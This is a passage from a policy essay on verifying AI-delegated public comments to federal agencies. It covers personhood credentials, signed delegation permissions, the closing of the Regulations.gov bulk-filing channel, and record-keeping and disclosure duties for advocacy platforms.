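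Suppose Regulations.gov gave each credential holder a separate code for each docket. The Coast Guard could then see that Dana had commented once on the drawbridge rule, but couldn't link that comment to one she had filed on a hospital rule. If she or her delegate tried to file a second comment on the drawbridge rule, it would have the same code as the first. A contractor who wanted to invent 1.5 million supporters would need 1.5 million credentials.

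That limit is the main benefit, but people could get around it. If agencies accepted credentials from five issuers, one person could get five and file five comments. People might also sell or lend their credentials. An issuer can make credentials expire after a year or so and cancel those it knows to be stolen, but each renewal takes honest holders time.

A personhood credential would stop its holder from filing thousands of comments under other people's names, but it wouldn't stop her from filing one, because it doesn't verify names. It also doesn't show who wrote a comment, since she could give the credential to an AI system.

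Who gets left out depends mostly on the issuer. An issuing office that requires a passport excludes people without one, just as an agency would if it required a passport itself. Several issuers with different requirements would bring more people in, but would let some hold more than one credential. Some people would also distrust any government list of credential holders, however little it revealed about what they did online.

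### A signed permission for the delegate

A personhood credential shows that some human being is behind a comment. A delegate also needs a way to show that a particular person gave it permission to file. South, Marro and colleagues proposed one in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025). Their design extends the standards that let people sign in to one website with an account from another, or give an app access to their calendar without sharing their password.

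One method of checking uses three digital records. In the first, an identity provider, such as a bank or a government login service, vouches for the user. The second identifies the AI agent. In the third, the user gives that agent permission to do certain things for a certain time. The website checks the signatures and refuses anything outside that permission.

For Dana, it could work like this:

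1. She signs in with her identity provider and tells it which delegate she is using.
2. She signs a permission for one comment on the drawbridge docket, valid until June 20.
3. The delegate sends the Coast Guard the comment and the permission.
4. The Coast Guard's system checks that the permission is genuine, hasn't expired and covers this docket. It then records the comment as authorized.

The permission could also contain a digital fingerprint of the final text, a short code that changes if anyone alters a word. The Coast Guard would then know that Dana had approved this exact comment. Without the fingerprint, it would know only that she had let the delegate comment on the bridges. A standing agent might have only a permission to "comment on transport rules that affect me", signed last winter. The agency could tell these kinds of permission apart and decide how much each should count.

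The agency wouldn't have to see Dana's notes or her other instructions. It might not need her name either, if the identity provider can vouch that a real person is behind her pseudonym. But the provider may learn which agencies she writes to, which is a good reason to let people choose a provider they trust.

If Dana changes her mind before the deadline, she can cancel the permission through the provider, and the Coast Guard's system will reject it at the next check. Canceling doesn't withdraw a comment the delegate has already filed, so the agency needs a separate way to withdraw it.

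The system can't show that Dana read the text before she signed. Her signature is also only as reliable as the identity check behind it. The biggest obstacle is that an agency would have to build a way to receive these permissions, and federal policy has recently moved away from that.

### The closed door for bulk filers

Regulations.gov used to let organizations file comments for their supporters directly from their own software. GSA asked each organization for its address, phone number and tax number to check its identity. The organization had to certify that, as far as it knew, its comments came from "real persons", and that it wouldn't file comments under fictitious or stolen names. It also had to show supporters the privacy notice and a link to the proposed rule. GSA could revoke the access of anyone who broke the terms.

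Requests were also limited to 500 an hour, so an organization needed at least 40 hours to file 20,000 comments.

GSA closed this channel in August 2025, though the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *GSA Disabled Advocacy Group Comment Tool* (2025) notes that people could still comment on Regulations.gov itself. The federal site no longer has an approved way for an organization's software, or for Dana's delegate, to file a comment for someone. An agent that can operate a web browser may still try the ordinary form, but even an honest agent has to get past a test meant to keep agents out.

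Advocacy software has changed accordingly. *Regulations.gov Guided Copy/Paste Workflow Now Available* (Frontanes, February 2026) describes the new process for organizations that use the EveryAction platform. Their supporters see a prewritten comment, click a button to copy it, follow a link to Regulations.gov, and paste and submit the text themselves.

Having each supporter handle and send the comment gives somewhat better evidence of authorization, but it takes more work. If the extra steps take two minutes, 20,000 supporters spend about 667 hours on them, and those who have trouble with forms will drop out first. The agency also can no longer tell which organization delivered a comment and block that organization, because 20,000 comments may arrive with nothing to show that the same campaign was behind them.

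### Duties for platforms

Reopening the channel with stricter terms would probably do more good than adding another test for every commenter. The old terms required an organization to believe that its commenters were real, but not to keep proof that each one had agreed. For each comment, a platform that files in bulk could record the text the person saw, what she clicked and when, and how the platform found her. If someone like Clewis complained, investigators could look up his record.

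Most of this record-keeping is automatic, so it takes little work for platforms and none for users. The agency could ask for a random sample of records and contact the people in them. It shouldn't collect every record, because a file showing what thousands of people think about a controversial rule would be valuable to a hacker and perhaps to a vindictive official. For the same reason, platforms should delete the records once the deadline for challenging the rule in court has passed.

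Platforms could also be required to name the client and whoever paid for the campaign. This disclosure wouldn't prove that any supporter had agreed, but it would help officials interpret the comments. It would also have answered a question that reporters in Southern California couldn't get answered. Paid campaigns often involve several layers of contractors and associations, so a rule that covered only the immediate client might reveal the name of a coalition but not who funds it. Requiring disclosure beyond the immediate client could discourage donors to unpopular causes, who may have good reasons to stay private.

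Duties like these could be too much for a neighborhood group that helps thirty people write to the Coast Guard. Applying them only above a threshold, say 500 comments in one docket, would spare the group, although some campaigns would split up to stay below it. Frequent audits of a platform's early batches would make splitting less attractive.

A dishonest operator could avoid the official channel and file through the public form, as Weiss's bot did with an old laptop and two borrowed locations, so agencies would still need email confirmation for comments that arrive outside a registered platform. Honest platforms would have a reason to register if their supporters could then skip email confirmation, since the platform would already have a record of each person's approval.
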